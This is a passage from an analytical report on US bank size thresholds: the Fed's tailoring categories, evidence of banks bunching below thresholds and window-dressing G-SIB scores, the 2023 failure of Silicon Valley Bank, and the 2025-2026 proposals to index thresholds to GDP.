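A bank can enter Category II or III by crossing a $75 billion line only if it has at least $100 billion in assets. Cross-border activity is the sum of the bank's claims on parties abroad and its debts to them. Nonbank assets are those held by subsidiaries that are not banks. Off-balance-sheet exposure is total exposure minus total assets. The funding measure gives more weight to short-term borrowing that is more likely to disappear in a panic.

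The categories also determined how often banks had to file living wills. According to SIFMA, G-SIBs would file every two years and other banks in Categories II and III every three years. American banks in Category IV no longer had to file.

State Street, for example, went into Category I as a G-SIB. Northern Trust had $126 billion in assets but went into Category II because its cross-border activity exceeded $75 billion. U.S. Bancorp, with $464 billion, went into Category III on size. Huntington, with $101 billion, went into Category IV, which Silicon Valley Bank's parent later joined before the bank failed in 2023. Northern Trust, a custodian with about a quarter of U.S. Bancorp's assets, thus came under stricter rules than U.S. Bancorp, in line with the scores.

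But Northern Trust reached Category II through an indicator that had contributed only about 5 of its 56 points. Custody and payments had contributed 40 points and best explained why banks' scores did not match their size, but the Fed included no indicator for them in its categories for banks below the G-SIB level. A custodian of the same size that did all its business within the United States could have ended up in Category IV with Huntington.

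The Fed had considered using the score for every category. Most commenters opposed this, arguing that separate indicators were simpler and more transparent, and that the Fed had designed its own version of the score for G-SIBs. The Fed agreed, and added that banks already reported most of the data for the separate indicators. It also rejected a weighted average of the indicators, because it considered a high level of any one risk enough to justify stricter rules. In an average, a bank's lack of foreign business could offset its heavy dependence on short-term funding. Separate thresholds prevent this, but a bank slightly below all of them gets no extra scrutiny for the combination.

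The reasons for the particular numbers were weak. The Fed chose $75 billion because it equals 30 to 75 percent of the assets of a bank in the middle band, and because the banks above that level accounted for the vast majority of each risk. It justified $700 billion mainly by citing Wachovia, which had $780 billion in assets when another bank bought it in distress in 2008, and whose losses had shaken the financial system. One case shows that a bank of that size can be dangerous, but not that a bank with $600 billion is less so. Congress set the $100 billion and $250 billion lines.

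Size therefore still determined whether a bank was placed in any category, unless it was a G-SIB. A bank with $95 billion in assets and $80 billion in short-term wholesale funding would be in no category, while one with $105 billion in assets and the same funding would be in Category III. Other indicators could make the rules stricter for a bank above $100 billion, but they could not bring in a smaller one, and low readings on them could not move a bank into a less strict category than the one set by its assets.

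In defense of size, the Fed pointed out that the correlation between banks' trading assets, a sign of complexity, and their total assets was over 90 percent from 2005 to 2018. The largest banks probably explain much of that correlation, as they do in the regressions. The Fed's average complexity scores for mid-2019 are more informative. They were 104.7 for the American G-SIBs, 12.0 for other banks above $250 billion, 3.5 for those between $100 billion and $250 billion, and 0.4 for those between $50 billion and $100 billion. Complexity rose with each size band, which supports using bands as a starting point, but the averages don't show how much banks within a band differ.

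All the dollar lines were again fixed amounts. Several commenters asked the Fed to index them to inflation, GDP or the growth of the banking system, while others warned that indexing could amplify booms and busts. The Fed replied that it could not index the two lines Congress had set, and that indexing the others would add complexity and uncertainty. It promised to review them periodically instead. FSOC had made a similar promise in 2012 about its screen for nonbanks.

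At the October 2019 meeting, Fed chair Jerome Powell asked about cliff effects for banks near the edge of a category. The staff answered that a bank's category depends on its average over four quarters, so a brief rise would not necessarily change it. Averaging also makes window dressing harder, because a bank would have to shrink its figures for several reporting dates instead of one. But the jump in requirements is just as large once a bank's average reaches the threshold, so a bank with $98 billion in assets still had a reason to hesitate to grow.

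## How banks behaved near the thresholds

Banks hesitate to cross asset thresholds. The clearest evidence comes from a lower threshold in the Dodd-Frank Act, $10 billion, because many more banks are close to it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau examines banks above that size, using a 924-page manual. These banks may charge merchants at most 21 cents plus 0.05 percent of each debit card purchase, about half the average fee before the cap. The original Act also required them to run their own stress tests every year.

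### Counting the banks just below a line

Economists measure bunching by counting the banks just below a threshold and subtracting the number that would be there if the threshold did not exist. They have to estimate the second number because it can't be observed. Cespedes (2022) studied banks that stayed just under $250 million in assets, a dividing line in the rules on lending to local communities. Cespedes estimated the expected distribution in two ways, by fitting a smooth curve to bank sizes and by using the sizes banks had before the rule.

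*Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), by Donald Morgan and Bryan Yang of the New York Fed, published in Liberty Street Economics, compares banks' quarterly asset reports from roughly the five years before and the five years after the Dodd-Frank Act. Among all reports of assets between $9 billion and $11 billion, the share below $10 billion rose from 48 percent before the Act to 77 percent afterwards. There was no similar shift between $7 billion and $9 billion or between $11 billion and $13 billion. The share of banks just under $10 billion that went above it and stayed there for a year fell from 15 percent to 7 percent. However, a bank that stays at $9.8 billion for three years appears in these data twelve times, so the data reflect fewer separate decisions than reports.

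Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, counted the holding companies within 20 percent of a threshold on either side:

| Threshold and period | Average number just below | Average number just above | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion, 2003 to 2006 | 10.5 | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| $10 billion, 2015 to 2017 | 22.6 | 8.1 | 3.3 |
| $50 billion, 2003 to 2006 | 6.5 | 4.5 | 1.6 |
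| $50 billion, 2015 to 2017 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 |

At $25 billion, where no major rule began, the ratio was 1.4 in both periods.

The $10 billion result is much stronger than the $50 billion one. If companies near $10 billion had split above and below the line in the same proportion as before the crisis, about 17 would have been below it in the later period. There were almost 23, an excess of about six. The same calculation at $50 billion gives an excess of about a third of a company. The ratio at $50 billion rose mainly because it is unstable with only five companies in the range. Morgan and Yang also found no systematic evidence of avoidance at that threshold.

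Changes to the thresholds provided a better test. *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), a Cleveland Fed paper by Jan-Peter Siedlarek and Isabella Wang, compares bank sizes before and after the 2019 tailoring rule, using data from 2016 to 2023. While the $50 billion threshold was in force, about three quarters of the observations between $40 billion and $60 billion were below it. After it was removed, that share fell and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often. Sizes around $90 billion had been fairly evenly spread before the change, but a cluster then formed there, just under the new entry threshold of $100 billion. This shift would be hard to explain if the rules had no effect on bank size.

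Banks continued to grow past the new thresholds. Five crossed $100 billion after the change, compared with four before, and four crossed $250 billion, compared with two. These counts are too small to conclude much from, especially since pandemic deposits and inflation were enlarging most banks.

### Slow growth, then a merger

Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just under the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly than other banks and charged higher interest rates. The higher rates suggest that these banks were limiting their growth to stay below the thresholds, since a bank that lacks customers would normally have to cut its rates. A bank that is limiting its own growth can turn away its least profitable borrowers.

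Many banks near $10 billion in assets only postponed their growth. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti found in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry* that banks grew more slowly as they approached the threshold and then faster as they crossed it. The slowdown came mainly from taking in deposits less quickly, and the faster growth came from buying other banks. Nicoletti told Knowledge@Wharton, as Treasury News Network reported, that a merger spreads the fixed costs of the new requirements over more assets. If those costs were $5 million a year, they would equal 5 cents per $100 of assets at a bank with $10 billion, but only 3.3 cents at a bank with $15 billion.

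The threshold poses a problem for regulators worried about bank size because it keeps some banks small for a few years, then gives them a reason to become much larger at once, often by buying a competitor that was also below the threshold.

Hou and Warusawitharana, however, cite a study by Kay, Manuszak and Vojtech, who concluded that banks affected by the debit-fee cap did not strategically avoid the $10 billion threshold. These banks recovered some of the lost income by charging depositors more. A bank that can pass on a cost has less reason to shrink, so this finding and the finding of avoidance may apply to different banks.

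### What staying small costs a bank

If a bank gives up profit to stay below a line, the rules above the line must cost it at least that much. Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used this reasoning to put a price on the Dodd-Frank Act. They assumed that without the rules bank sizes would follow a power law, in which the number of banks falls steadily as size increases, and they fitted their model to data from mid-2010 to mid-2018. They then looked for the marginal bank, the largest one that would still rather shrink to the line than comply. Its size determines the cost:

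cost as a share of profit = 1 − (1 + d) × e^(−d)

Here d is the natural logarithm of the marginal bank's preferred size divided by the threshold. Without the $10 billion threshold, the marginal bank would have had about $11 billion in assets, so d is about 0.095 and the cost is about 0.4 percent of profit. The full estimate was 0.41 percent at $10 billion and another 0.11 percent at $50 billion. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the two costs total $4.16 million a year, with less than $1 million due to the $50 billion threshold. The method found no cost at $20 billion or $40 billion, where there was no threshold, or at $10 billion or $50 billion before 2010.

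Harris Simmons had reported far higher costs at Zions, which had only slightly more than $50 billion in assets. Alvero and colleagues suspect that banks inflate such figures to win relief from the rules. That is plausible, but their own estimate looks too low. Morgan and Yang cite an estimate by Fed economists that the debit-fee cap alone costs banks with more than $10 billion in assets a total of about $10 billion a year. If banks lost this income in proportion to their assets, a bank with $10 billion in assets would lose roughly $6 million a year. The bunching estimate by Alvero and colleagues implies a cost of about $0.7 million for all the rules that begin at that size.

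The formula helps to explain the gap. In the model, a bank that is 9 percent smaller than it would like to be loses only 0.4 percent of its profit, because the loans it forgoes would have earned barely more than the cost of the deposits funding them. Real banks may find shrinking more expensive. They would have to turn away depositors, and a bank that hopes to reach $30 billion gives up far more than one year's profit on its last few loans by staying at $9.9 billion. Fewer banks would then bunch below the threshold than the model predicts for a given regulatory cost, so using the model to infer that cost from the small cluster would underestimate it.

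### Window dressing of the G-SIB score

A score built from 13 indicators isn't necessarily harder to manipulate than a single asset figure, because a bank can lower its score by reducing whichever indicator is cheapest to change. For many large banks, that is the notional amount of over-the-counter derivatives, meaning the sums used to calculate payments on the contracts.

A bank that pays a fixed interest rate on a $100 million swap and receives the same rate on a $90 million swap has a total notional amount of $190 million, but is exposed to interest rates on only $10 million. It can replace both contracts with one $10 million swap, a practice traders call compression. This cuts the bank's notional amount by about 95 percent without changing its market risk. Outside vendors run compression for many banks at once and can finish before the end of the year.

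Derivatives make up only a fifteenth of the Basel score. A bank with 9 percent of the world's contracts would lower its score by about 8 points if it cut them by 13 percent. That would not change its capital surcharge in the middle of a 100-point bucket, but if it kept the bank below a boundary, the bank would avoid an extra capital requirement of at least 0.5 percent of risk-weighted assets.

Berry, Khan and Rezende (2020), in *How Do U.S. Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Their Capital Surcharges?*, compared the eight American G-SIBs with about 20 other large US banks from late 2013 to the third quarter of 2019. They measured how much each indicator changed at the G-SIBs in the fourth quarter, relative to the change at the other banks. The figures that the Federal Reserve published with their note include these:

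| Indicator | Fourth-quarter change at G-SIBs relative to other banks |
|---|---|
| Over-the-counter derivatives | −13.4% |
| Underwriting | −5.8% |
| Cross-border liabilities | −5.7% |
| Cross-border claims | −3.5% |
| Payments | −2.9% |
| Total exposures | −0.8% |
| Assets in custody | +0.1% |
| Level 3 assets | +3.3% |

Only the fall in derivatives was statistically significant. Berry and colleagues also had quarterly data on interest-rate contracts going back to 1996, so they could check whether the G-SIBs had always cut derivatives in December. After the surcharge began in 2016, the year-end drop grew by about 10 percentage points for swaps and 24 for forwards, compared with other banks. Options did not change.

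European banks use more methods. Behn, Mangiante and colleagues examined EU banks that report for the G-SIB exercise in *Does the G-SIB framework incentivise window-dressing behaviour?* (2018), and later found year-end drops in size and cross-border activity. In *Is window dressing by banks systemically important?*, Garcia, Lewrick and Sečnik found that G-SIBs in the EU cut their derivatives as well as their claims on other financial firms and debts to them. They estimate that between 2014 and 2020, up to 13 banks had lower capital requirements than their scores at neighboring quarter-ends would have produced, and that three of these avoided G-SIB status. American banks are unlikely to avoid it that way. In the sample used in *How Do Global Systemically Important Banks Lower Capital Surcharges?* (Berry, Khan and Rezende, 2021), the highest score of any US bank that was not a G-SIB was 62,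 less than half the cutoff.

Some of the December drop would happen without any capital rule, since clients trade less over the holidays and banks have other year-end reports to prepare. In the Basel Committee working paper *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024) separated the rule's effect from these other causes by looking at each bank's position relative to a bucket boundary. Of the 70 banks in their quarterly data, which ran from 2010 to mid-2022, 15 were usually no more than 40 points below a boundary and so had the most to gain. Until 2016 these 15 banks reduced their derivatives at year-end by about 5 percent, as the other banks did. By 2019 they were reducing them by more than 20 percent, while the other banks' reductions had hardly changed.

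After adjusting for size, business model and country, Naylor and colleagues attributed 8 percentage points of the drop to the G-SIB rules. They put the total at about €30 trillion a year, or 5 percent of all such derivatives worldwide. The formula printed in their paper adds the fall before year-end to the rebound afterwards without halving the sum. If they used it as printed, every percentage is double what it should be, and the correct total is about €14 trillion. Their text treats the results as ordinary percentages, so the formula may be a misprint. Doubling would not affect the contrast between the two groups. The difference was no longer statistically significant in 2020 and 2021. One possible reason, at least for 2021, is that fewer of the 15 banks were just below a boundary that year.

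Kamil Pliszka and Carina Schlam of Germany's central bank reached a similar conclusion. According to their abstract, which the blogger himaginary (2025) quotes in *G-SIBsはウィンドウ・ドレッシング行動を取っているか?*, G-SIBs cut their year-end exposures by about twice as much as other banks and reverse the cuts early the next year, and banks near a boundary do this the most.

The Financial Services Forum, the American G-SIBs' trade group, rejects the charge. Its paper *GSIB scores and window dressing* plots the change in each US bank's score from the third quarter to the fourth between 2018 and 2023. Scores rose at some G-SIBs and fell at others, much as they did at banks with no surcharge to avoid, and the Forum concludes that there is no "smoking gun". This is weak evidence against window dressing, because only banks near a boundary have much reason to act, and a large cut in one indicator barely changes the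 total score. The Forum's claim that nobody has shown intent is stronger, since a pattern across 15 banks cannot prove why any one of them reduced its derivatives in a particular December.

Window-dressing also hurts banks that don't do it, because their shares of the world total rise when other banks shrink for the reporting date.

### The Basel Committee's response

Banks were shrinking their repos (short-term loans secured by bonds) just before each quarter ended, which raised their reported leverage ratio, a measure of capital against total exposures. The Basel Committee called such window dressing "unacceptable" in 2018. It acted first on the leverage ratio, telling banks in 2019 to disclose daily averages for repos and similar transactions alongside the quarter-end figures.

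In March 2024 the Committee proposed to extend averaging to the G-SIB score. It asked banks whether to average daily, month-end or quarter-end figures for their indicators, and preferred daily ones, according to Retail Banker International's *Big banks called out for window dressing their balance sheets*. The Fed made a similar proposal for American banks. The Forum objected to the cost of collecting so much data.

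### Whether a smaller bank is a safer one

A size rule may be intended partly to keep banks below the threshold. Morgan and Yang cite a speech by Jeremy Stein, then a Fed governor, who compared capital requirements that rise with size to a progressive tax. If very large banks impose costs on everyone else, a rule that makes growth more expensive will discourage some of it, as the regulator intended. Hou and Warusawitharana found that the assets of banks above $250 billion fell sharply relative to GDP between 2009 and 2017, though they did not claim that regulation caused the decline.

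This defense is stronger for some thresholds than for others. Nobody thinks a $10 billion bank threatens the financial system, so keeping it at $9.9 billion brings little benefit to offset the loans it doesn't make. There is also little benefit when a bank cuts its derivatives in December and adds them back in January. A bank that kept its contracts compressed all year might be easier to wind up, because it would have fewer of them to untangle.

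None of these studies measures whether banks became safer. Bunching shows that a bank cared about the threshold, but a bank could stay under $50 billion while making riskier loans. The banks that bunch are also unusual. Qian observed in *Strategically Staying Small* that Cespedes's results apply mostly to banks close to the threshold with limited growth potential. A bank that expects to double in size will cross anyway, so its behavior is weak evidence of what the rules cost it.

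### Designs that leave less to avoid

A bank gains little by shrinking for a single date if the rule uses its average size over a period. The best evidence comes from the leverage ratio, because some countries already required daily averages while EU banks could use quarter-end figures. Research by Aldasoro and others, which Naylor and colleagues summarize, found that EU banks withdrew from repo markets at quarter-end significantly more than banks elsewhere. Berry and colleagues found no year-end drop in the two American indicators that banks report as averages, but this is weaker evidence because most of the indicators that banks report for a single date did not drop significantly either.

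Averaging a bank's assets over time does not stop it from avoiding a threshold by staying small. US regulators used a four-quarter average of assets for the Dodd-Frank thresholds, and banks still clustered below $10 billion.

Phasing in duties deals with that problem more directly. Siedlarek and Wang found less bunching at $250 billion than at $100 billion, and they suggest this is because requirements increase less at the higher threshold. A bank that reaches $100 billion faces Fed stress tests and liquidity rules for the first time, while at $250 billion it mostly faces stricter versions of both. There are so few banks near $250 billion that this evidence is suggestive at best.

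The G-SIB buckets are gradual too, but each boundary gives the banks just below it a reason to window-dress. The Basel Committee could replace the buckets with a continuous scale. If the requirement rose by 0.005 percentage points for every point of score, the 8 points in the earlier example would save a bank 0.04 percent of risk-weighted assets instead of 0.5 percent. Banks now near a boundary would have much less incentive to window-dress, but every G-SIB would have a small incentive every year, so a continuous scale would probably work best with daily averages.

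Using several indicators helps only if a bank cannot choose the easiest one to stay under. A weighted score lets a bank offset growth in one activity by trimming another. If crossing any one of several thresholds is enough, the bank has to stay below all of them. The Fed's rule on trading risk, for example, covers banks whose trading assets and liabilities reach either $1 billion or 10 percent of total assets, so it can cover a small bank with a large trading business even if that business is below $1 billion. Hou and Warusawitharana found that all 30 firms under the rule at the end of 2017 had passed $1 billion, so none was covered because of the percentage test alone.

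## 2023 to 2026: bank failures, and the plan to tie thresholds to the economy

Three American banks with more than $100 billion in assets failed between March and May 2023. None was a G-SIB, and all three had less than $250 billion in assets, the threshold above which the 2018 law still applied enhanced prudential standards automatically.

| Bank | Closed | Total assets, end of 2022 | Share of deposits above the insurance limit | Tailoring category |
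|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Bank | March 10 | $209 billion | About 94% | IV, through its holding company |
| Signature Bank | March 12 | $110 billion | About 90% | None |
| First Republic Bank | May 1 | $213 billion | About 68% | None |

Signature was also large enough for Category IV, but that category applied only to holding companies, and neither Signature nor First Republic had one. A briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, *What we're learning from the collapse of SVB and Signature* (2023), nonetheless puts Signature in Category IV. Labonte and Perkins had found one bank without a holding company above $50 billion in 2017, when First Republic held about $88 billion. So the gap in the law was well known before 2023, though few people seem to have worried about it.

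Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the cash of technology start-ups. Its deposits grew rapidly during the pandemic, and the bank put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rose in 2022, the bonds lost value, and start-ups that could no longer raise money easily began to spend their deposits. On March 8, 2023, SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, and the bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, the day California's regulator closed it.

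The run spread within hours. Signature, whose customers included law firms and cryptocurrency businesses, lost about a fifth of its deposits on March 10. First Republic had lent to wealthy households at low fixed rates, so rising rates had hurt it too. It lost about $100 billion in deposits by the end of March, even though eleven large banks had deposited $30 billion with it to calm its customers.

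### Why officials treated two mid-sized banks as systemic

Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer. The FDIC must normally deal with a failed bank in the way that costs its insurance fund least, which can mean losses for customers with deposits above that limit. The law allows an exception if two thirds of the FDIC's board and two thirds of the Fed's board recommend it, and the Treasury Secretary then finds that the cheapest method would seriously harm the economy or financial stability. On March 12, 2023, officials used the exception for SVB and Signature, and the FDIC protected every depositor in full.

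They feared that losses at these two banks would lead uninsured depositors at other banks to withdraw their money on Monday morning. The danger came more from what depositors would infer about similar banks than from what SVB owed other financial firms. Cecchetti and Schoenholtz had made a similar point in 2018 about the mid-sized lenders that collapsed in 2008.

First Republic didn't need the exception, because JPMorgan Chase bought most of the bank and took over all its deposits. The sale made JPMorgan, already the highest-scoring American G-SIB, even larger.

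The March 12 decision shows what officials believed over one weekend, and nobody knows what would have happened if uninsured depositors had lost money. Officials probably would not have called Signature, a $110 billion bank, systemic if it had failed alone in a calm month. If so, its systemic importance depended heavily on when it failed, which neither an asset threshold nor a G-SIB score takes into account.

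### What the earlier rules would have required of SVB

Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, led a review of SVB's failure, which the Fed published in April 2023. Fed staff worked out which duties SVB's holding company would have had if Congress and the Fed had kept the old rules. The company had passed $50 billion in assets before the law changed in 2018. It then grew from $71 billion at the end of 2019 to $211 billion at the end of 2021.

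| Duty | Under the rules in force | Under the earlier rules |
|---|---|---|
| First capital plan | April 2022 | April 2019 |
| First living will for the holding company | None required | July 2019 |
| First stress test by the Fed | 2024, then every other year | 2020, then every year |
| Stress tests by the company itself | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Every quarter, from the third quarter of 2022 | Every month |
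| 30-day liquidity rule | A 70 percent version, from the fourth quarter of 2023 | The full version |
| Losses on bonds the bank might sell | The bank could leave them out of its capital | The bank had to count them |

When the rules start to apply to a bank may matter more than how strict they are. SVB's group failed without ever having gone through a Fed stress test, although it had been above $100 billion for more than two years. Part of the delay came from the transition periods in the rules, and part came from the four-quarter average that regulators use to measure a bank's size. Under this average, a bank growing as fast as SVB officially reaches a threshold some time after its actual assets do.

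Some of the duties in the right-hand column would have applied to SVB only because of its foreign exposure. Before 2019, the full liquidity rule and the rule on bond losses applied to groups with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB passed the foreign-exposure threshold in the second quarter of 2020. If it hadn't, it would have faced only the weaker liquidity rule for mid-sized groups, which bankregblog's *The Biden Administration's Fact Sheet on the Regulation of Large Regional Banks* describes as effectively 70 percent of the full rule. Fed staff estimated that SVB would have met a 70 percent requirement in every month of its last year.

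So the finding that SVB would have broken the old liquidity rule depends on its foreign exposure, which had little to do with the run. The Fed also noted that SVB might have kept that exposure under $10 billion to avoid the stricter rules.

### Whether the old liquidity rule would have been enough

The 30-day rule sets a minimum for the liquidity coverage ratio:

liquidity coverage ratio = easily sold assets ÷ net withdrawals expected in 30 days of stress

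The full rule required a ratio of at least 100 percent. The Fed estimated that SVB's ratio was about 91 percent in December 2022, a shortfall of $8 billion, and 83 percent in February 2023, a shortfall of $14 billion. The February figures imply that projected withdrawals under the rule were about $80 billion over 30 days. SVB's customers withdrew or were about to withdraw $142 billion in two days. To cover that, the bank would have needed a ratio of roughly 175 percent. *Don't rush to undo the tailoring of bank liquidity requirements*, an opinion article in American Banker, puts the necessary ratio at 200 percent, twice what the largest banks must hold.

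This calculation shows that compliance would not have let SVB survive the run that actually happened, but not that the same run would have happened if SVB had complied. On the Fed's figures, SVB would have been slightly below 100 percent in March 2022 and at 73 percent that September. It would have had to publish its ratios every quarter, which would have given its managers a reason to raise cash many months before customers panicked.

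The other duties would probably have helped less. Counting losses on bonds SVB might sell would have cut its main capital ratio from 12.1 to 10.4 percent, still well above the 7 percent it needed. But SVB had classified most of its bonds as ones it intended to keep until they matured. Those bonds had lost about $15 billion in value by the end of 2022, more than the bank's $13.7 billion of top-quality capital, and neither the old rules nor the new ones counted that loss.

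Earlier stress tests might also have missed the problem. SVB needed a test in which interest rates rose, but they fell in the Fed's severe scenario for 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*. The tests that SVB would have had to run itself might have had a better chance of finding the problem, because it would have had to design scenarios around its own weaknesses.

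### The dispute over blame

Barr's review blamed the bank's managers first, then its supervisors, and also the changes of 2018 and 2019. In its summary of the findings, the Federal Reserve (2023) argued that these changes had lowered standards, made supervision more complicated and encouraged examiners to be less assertive. The reviewers were more careful about the effect of the rules themselves, writing that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure" but would probably have made the bank more resilient (quoted in regreport.info's *Bank’s board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB*, 2023).

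Randal Quarles, Barr's predecessor, who had overseen the 2019 changes, replied that the review contained "no evidence" that they had impeded effective supervision, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank* pointed instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate increases. But the rate increases hurt every bank with long-term bonds, and most of those banks survived, so the increases explain the timing of SVB's failure better than they explain why SVB in particular failed.

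Examiners had already found weaknesses close to the ones that destroyed SVB, which makes the case against supervision stronger. On November 2, 2021, sixteen months before the bank failed, they opened six formal findings about its liquidity, according to the Federal Reserve's list. Two required immediate attention. The other four covered the bank's emergency funding plan, its limits on liquidity risk, the design of its internal stress tests and the way it sorted deposits by how likely they were to be withdrawn.

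Michelle Bowman, who now has Barr's former job, has a different account of what went wrong. In her January speech *Modernizing supervision and regulation*, Bowman (2026) argued that supervision had become so unfocused that examiners and the bank overlooked or played down the bank's interest-rate and liquidity risks. The November 2021 findings fit "played down" better than "overlooked". An outside review that Bowman commissioned found that examiners were slow to act on risks they had identified, according to 杨's *美联储拟大改银行监管机制*, a report on a Chinese financial news site.

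The evidence supports only limited criticism of the 2018 and 2019 changes. They delayed some duties by years and removed others, including the full liquidity rule, which would have exposed a shortage of liquid assets at SVB. But SVB had more than $100 billion in assets when it failed, so it was already under closer supervision, and its examiners had the power to demand changes. A threshold can bring a bank under closer supervision, but it can't ensure that supervisors act on what examiners find.

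### What the size test left out

SVB stood out because of who its depositors were and how fast it had grown. Its customers were mostly young companies backed by the same group of investors. Nearly all had deposits far above the $250,000 insurance limit, and they could move the money by phone. Shearman & Sterling's *The Regulatory Post Mortem Reports on Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank* lists concentration in start-ups and reliance on uninsured deposits among the risks that the managers had failed to control. Total assets measure neither risk, so a $209 billion bank funded by insured household savings would have been the same size but much less likely to suffer a run.

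The G-SIB score would not have done much better, since none of its indicators measures growth or the uninsured share of deposits. One indicator in the tailoring categories, short-term wholesale funding, came closer because it includes some large deposits from financial firms. SVB's total passed $50 billion in December 2022, enough to bring a Category IV bank under the 70 percent liquidity rule, but SVB would not have had to comply until the fourth quarter of 2023.

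Regulators could have built a better warning from figures that banks already reported, such as uninsured deposits, annual growth and unrealized bond losses, though these indicators are easy to choose in hindsight. A rule based on uninsured deposits alone would have raised many false alarms, because the big custody banks also rely heavily on them and none failed. Combining the three indicators might have worked better, but three bank failures are too few to set cutoffs with any confidence.

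Most of these features make a bank more likely to fail, whereas the thresholds for enhanced standards were supposed to reflect the damage a failure would do. In 2023 the likelihood of failure and the damage from it were hard to separate, because SVB's uninsured depositors made a run likely and the presence of uninsured depositors at other banks allowed it to spread.

Regulators first responded by trying to tighten the rules for banks with more than $100 billion in assets. In July 2023 they proposed that all these banks count losses on bonds they might sell, but they never finished that version. By 2025 the discussion had turned to raising the thresholds.

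### A fixed line in a growing economy

The drift of a fixed dollar threshold is easy to calculate. If nominal GDP grows at a rate g, the threshold's share of GDP after t years is:

share after t years = starting share ÷ (1 + g)^t

If nominal GDP grows 5 percent a year, a fixed threshold falls by half relative to GDP in about 14 years. Recent growth has been faster because of the inflation that followed the pandemic. The data analysis *Bowman’s GDP-linked proposal would lift bank thresholds by 42%* found that nominal GDP has grown 41.8 percent since the Fed last set its thresholds in 2019. A bank that had $80 billion in assets then and grew at the same rate would now have $113 billion, which would put it in Category IV even though it had not grown relative to the economy.

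Bowman made this argument in the January speech, complaining that banks with stable growth and an unchanged business cross thresholds and face heavier rules. "A simple solution," she said, would be to adjust the thresholds by nominal GDP. She also asked whether size alone was the best test, and suggested considering a bank's business model and risk profile. Considering business model and risk is more relevant to the 2023 failures than indexing is. SVB roughly tripled in size in two years, while nominal GDP grew by about a tenth, so indexing would hardly have changed when SVB crossed the threshold.

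The result also depends on the starting date. The J.P. Morgan analyst Vivek Juneja measured growth from the end of 2018 and got 49 percent, Banking Dive reported. The 41.8 percent estimate starts a year later, which makes the indexed value of the $700 billion threshold about $50 billion lower. Juneja also thought U.S. Bancorp had been selling and repackaging assets to delay reaching that threshold. If so, the bank was avoiding a threshold far above the $10 billion one, where economists have best documented avoidance.

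### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

The FDIC acted first, finalizing a rule in November 2025 that raised some of its own thresholds, including those that determine which banks need outside audits. It tied them to CPI-W, the consumer price index that Waller later opposed as a basis for the G-SIB surcharge. These thresholds mostly concern small banks, so the rule did not change the tailoring categories.

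Several bills in Congress would change the thresholds set in law. Representative Andy Barr's TIER Act, H.R. 6553, would raise the $100 billion threshold to $150 billion and the $250 billion threshold to $370 billion, then index both to GDP, with adjustments every five years (PolicySoup, *TIER Act of 2025*). A House committee approved it in December 2025 (ABA Banking Journal, *House committee advances ABA-backed bills*, 2025). In January 2026, Barr and the committee's chairman, French Hill, introduced a wider package, the Main Street Capital Access Act, which at that point also included indexing. The House passed a package under that name in July with votes from both parties, but it would need 60 votes in the Senate (Williams, *Bank deregulatory bill passes House, goes to Senate*, 2026). Senator Katie Britt prepared a separate indexing bill in September (Williams, *Sen. Britt to introduce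 GOP-led indexing bill*, 2026).

The Fed can act on part of this without Congress. On September 25, 2026, Reuters reported that the Fed was drafting a plan to raise the top threshold from $700 billion to nearly $1 trillion and the threshold for some requirements from $100 billion to nearly $150 billion. *美联储，酝酿大动作* (证券时报, 2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of the Reuters story, estimates the new thresholds more exactly at $960 billion and $150 billion. These are increases of 37 and 50 percent, so a single growth rate could not have produced both without substantial rounding.

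U.S. Bancorp, Capital One, PNC and Truist would gain the most room to grow before facing daily reporting to regulators and parts of the coming capital rules. Zions, which had fought to escape the rules that applied at $50 billion, could pass $100 billion without taking on every duty that now begins there. Pinnacle Financial Partners, already between $100 billion and $150 billion, might lose some of its existing duties.

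Only Congress can remove the requirement that banks above $100 billion take the Fed's stress tests, or raise the $250 billion line for automatic enhanced standards. The Fed itself added the capital planning, liquidity and reporting rules at $100 billion and created the $700 billion tier, so it can change those. If the Fed acts alone, a bank with $120 billion would still take stress tests but could be free of some other rules. The jump in requirements at $100 billion would be smaller, and there would be another at $150 billion. That might reduce bunching below the thresholds, because banks seem to bunch more where requirements rise most.

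Supporters and opponents both expect more mergers. Banks with between $50 billion and $700 billion in assets announced only 33 acquisitions of other banks in the past decade, according to S&P figures in the same account. James Stevens, a lawyer at Troutman Pepper Locke, expects boards to start judging deals on their merits instead of on whether they cross a threshold. Critics of consolidation worry about weaker competition and greater systemic risk. With a higher threshold, banks have one less reason to avoid merging, and those that had already decided to cross the old threshold have one less reason to make the merger very large.

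In October Bowman announced that the Fed would consider the new thresholds later in the year, along with an automatic update every five years. In testimony on December 1 she said the proposal was still in development, so the Fed had not yet published it for comment. According to EconoTimes, the proposal would cover fixed-dollar thresholds in regulations that the Fed writes alone. Some of these thresholds are four decades old, and Bowman emphasized the burden on small banks. The liquidity coverage ratio and the main capital rules are joint regulations, so the Fed could not change their thresholds without the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency.

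Updating every five years is simpler than updating every year, but it leaves room for avoidance. If GDP grew 5 percent a year, a threshold of $150 billion would fall about 22 percent relative to GDP over five years and then jump to $191 billion. A bank with $149 billion in the fourth year would have a strong reason to stop growing until the update. The Fed's proposal for the G-SIB surcharge would make yearly adjustments based on a three-year average, which would produce much smaller steps.

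### Where an indexed line should start

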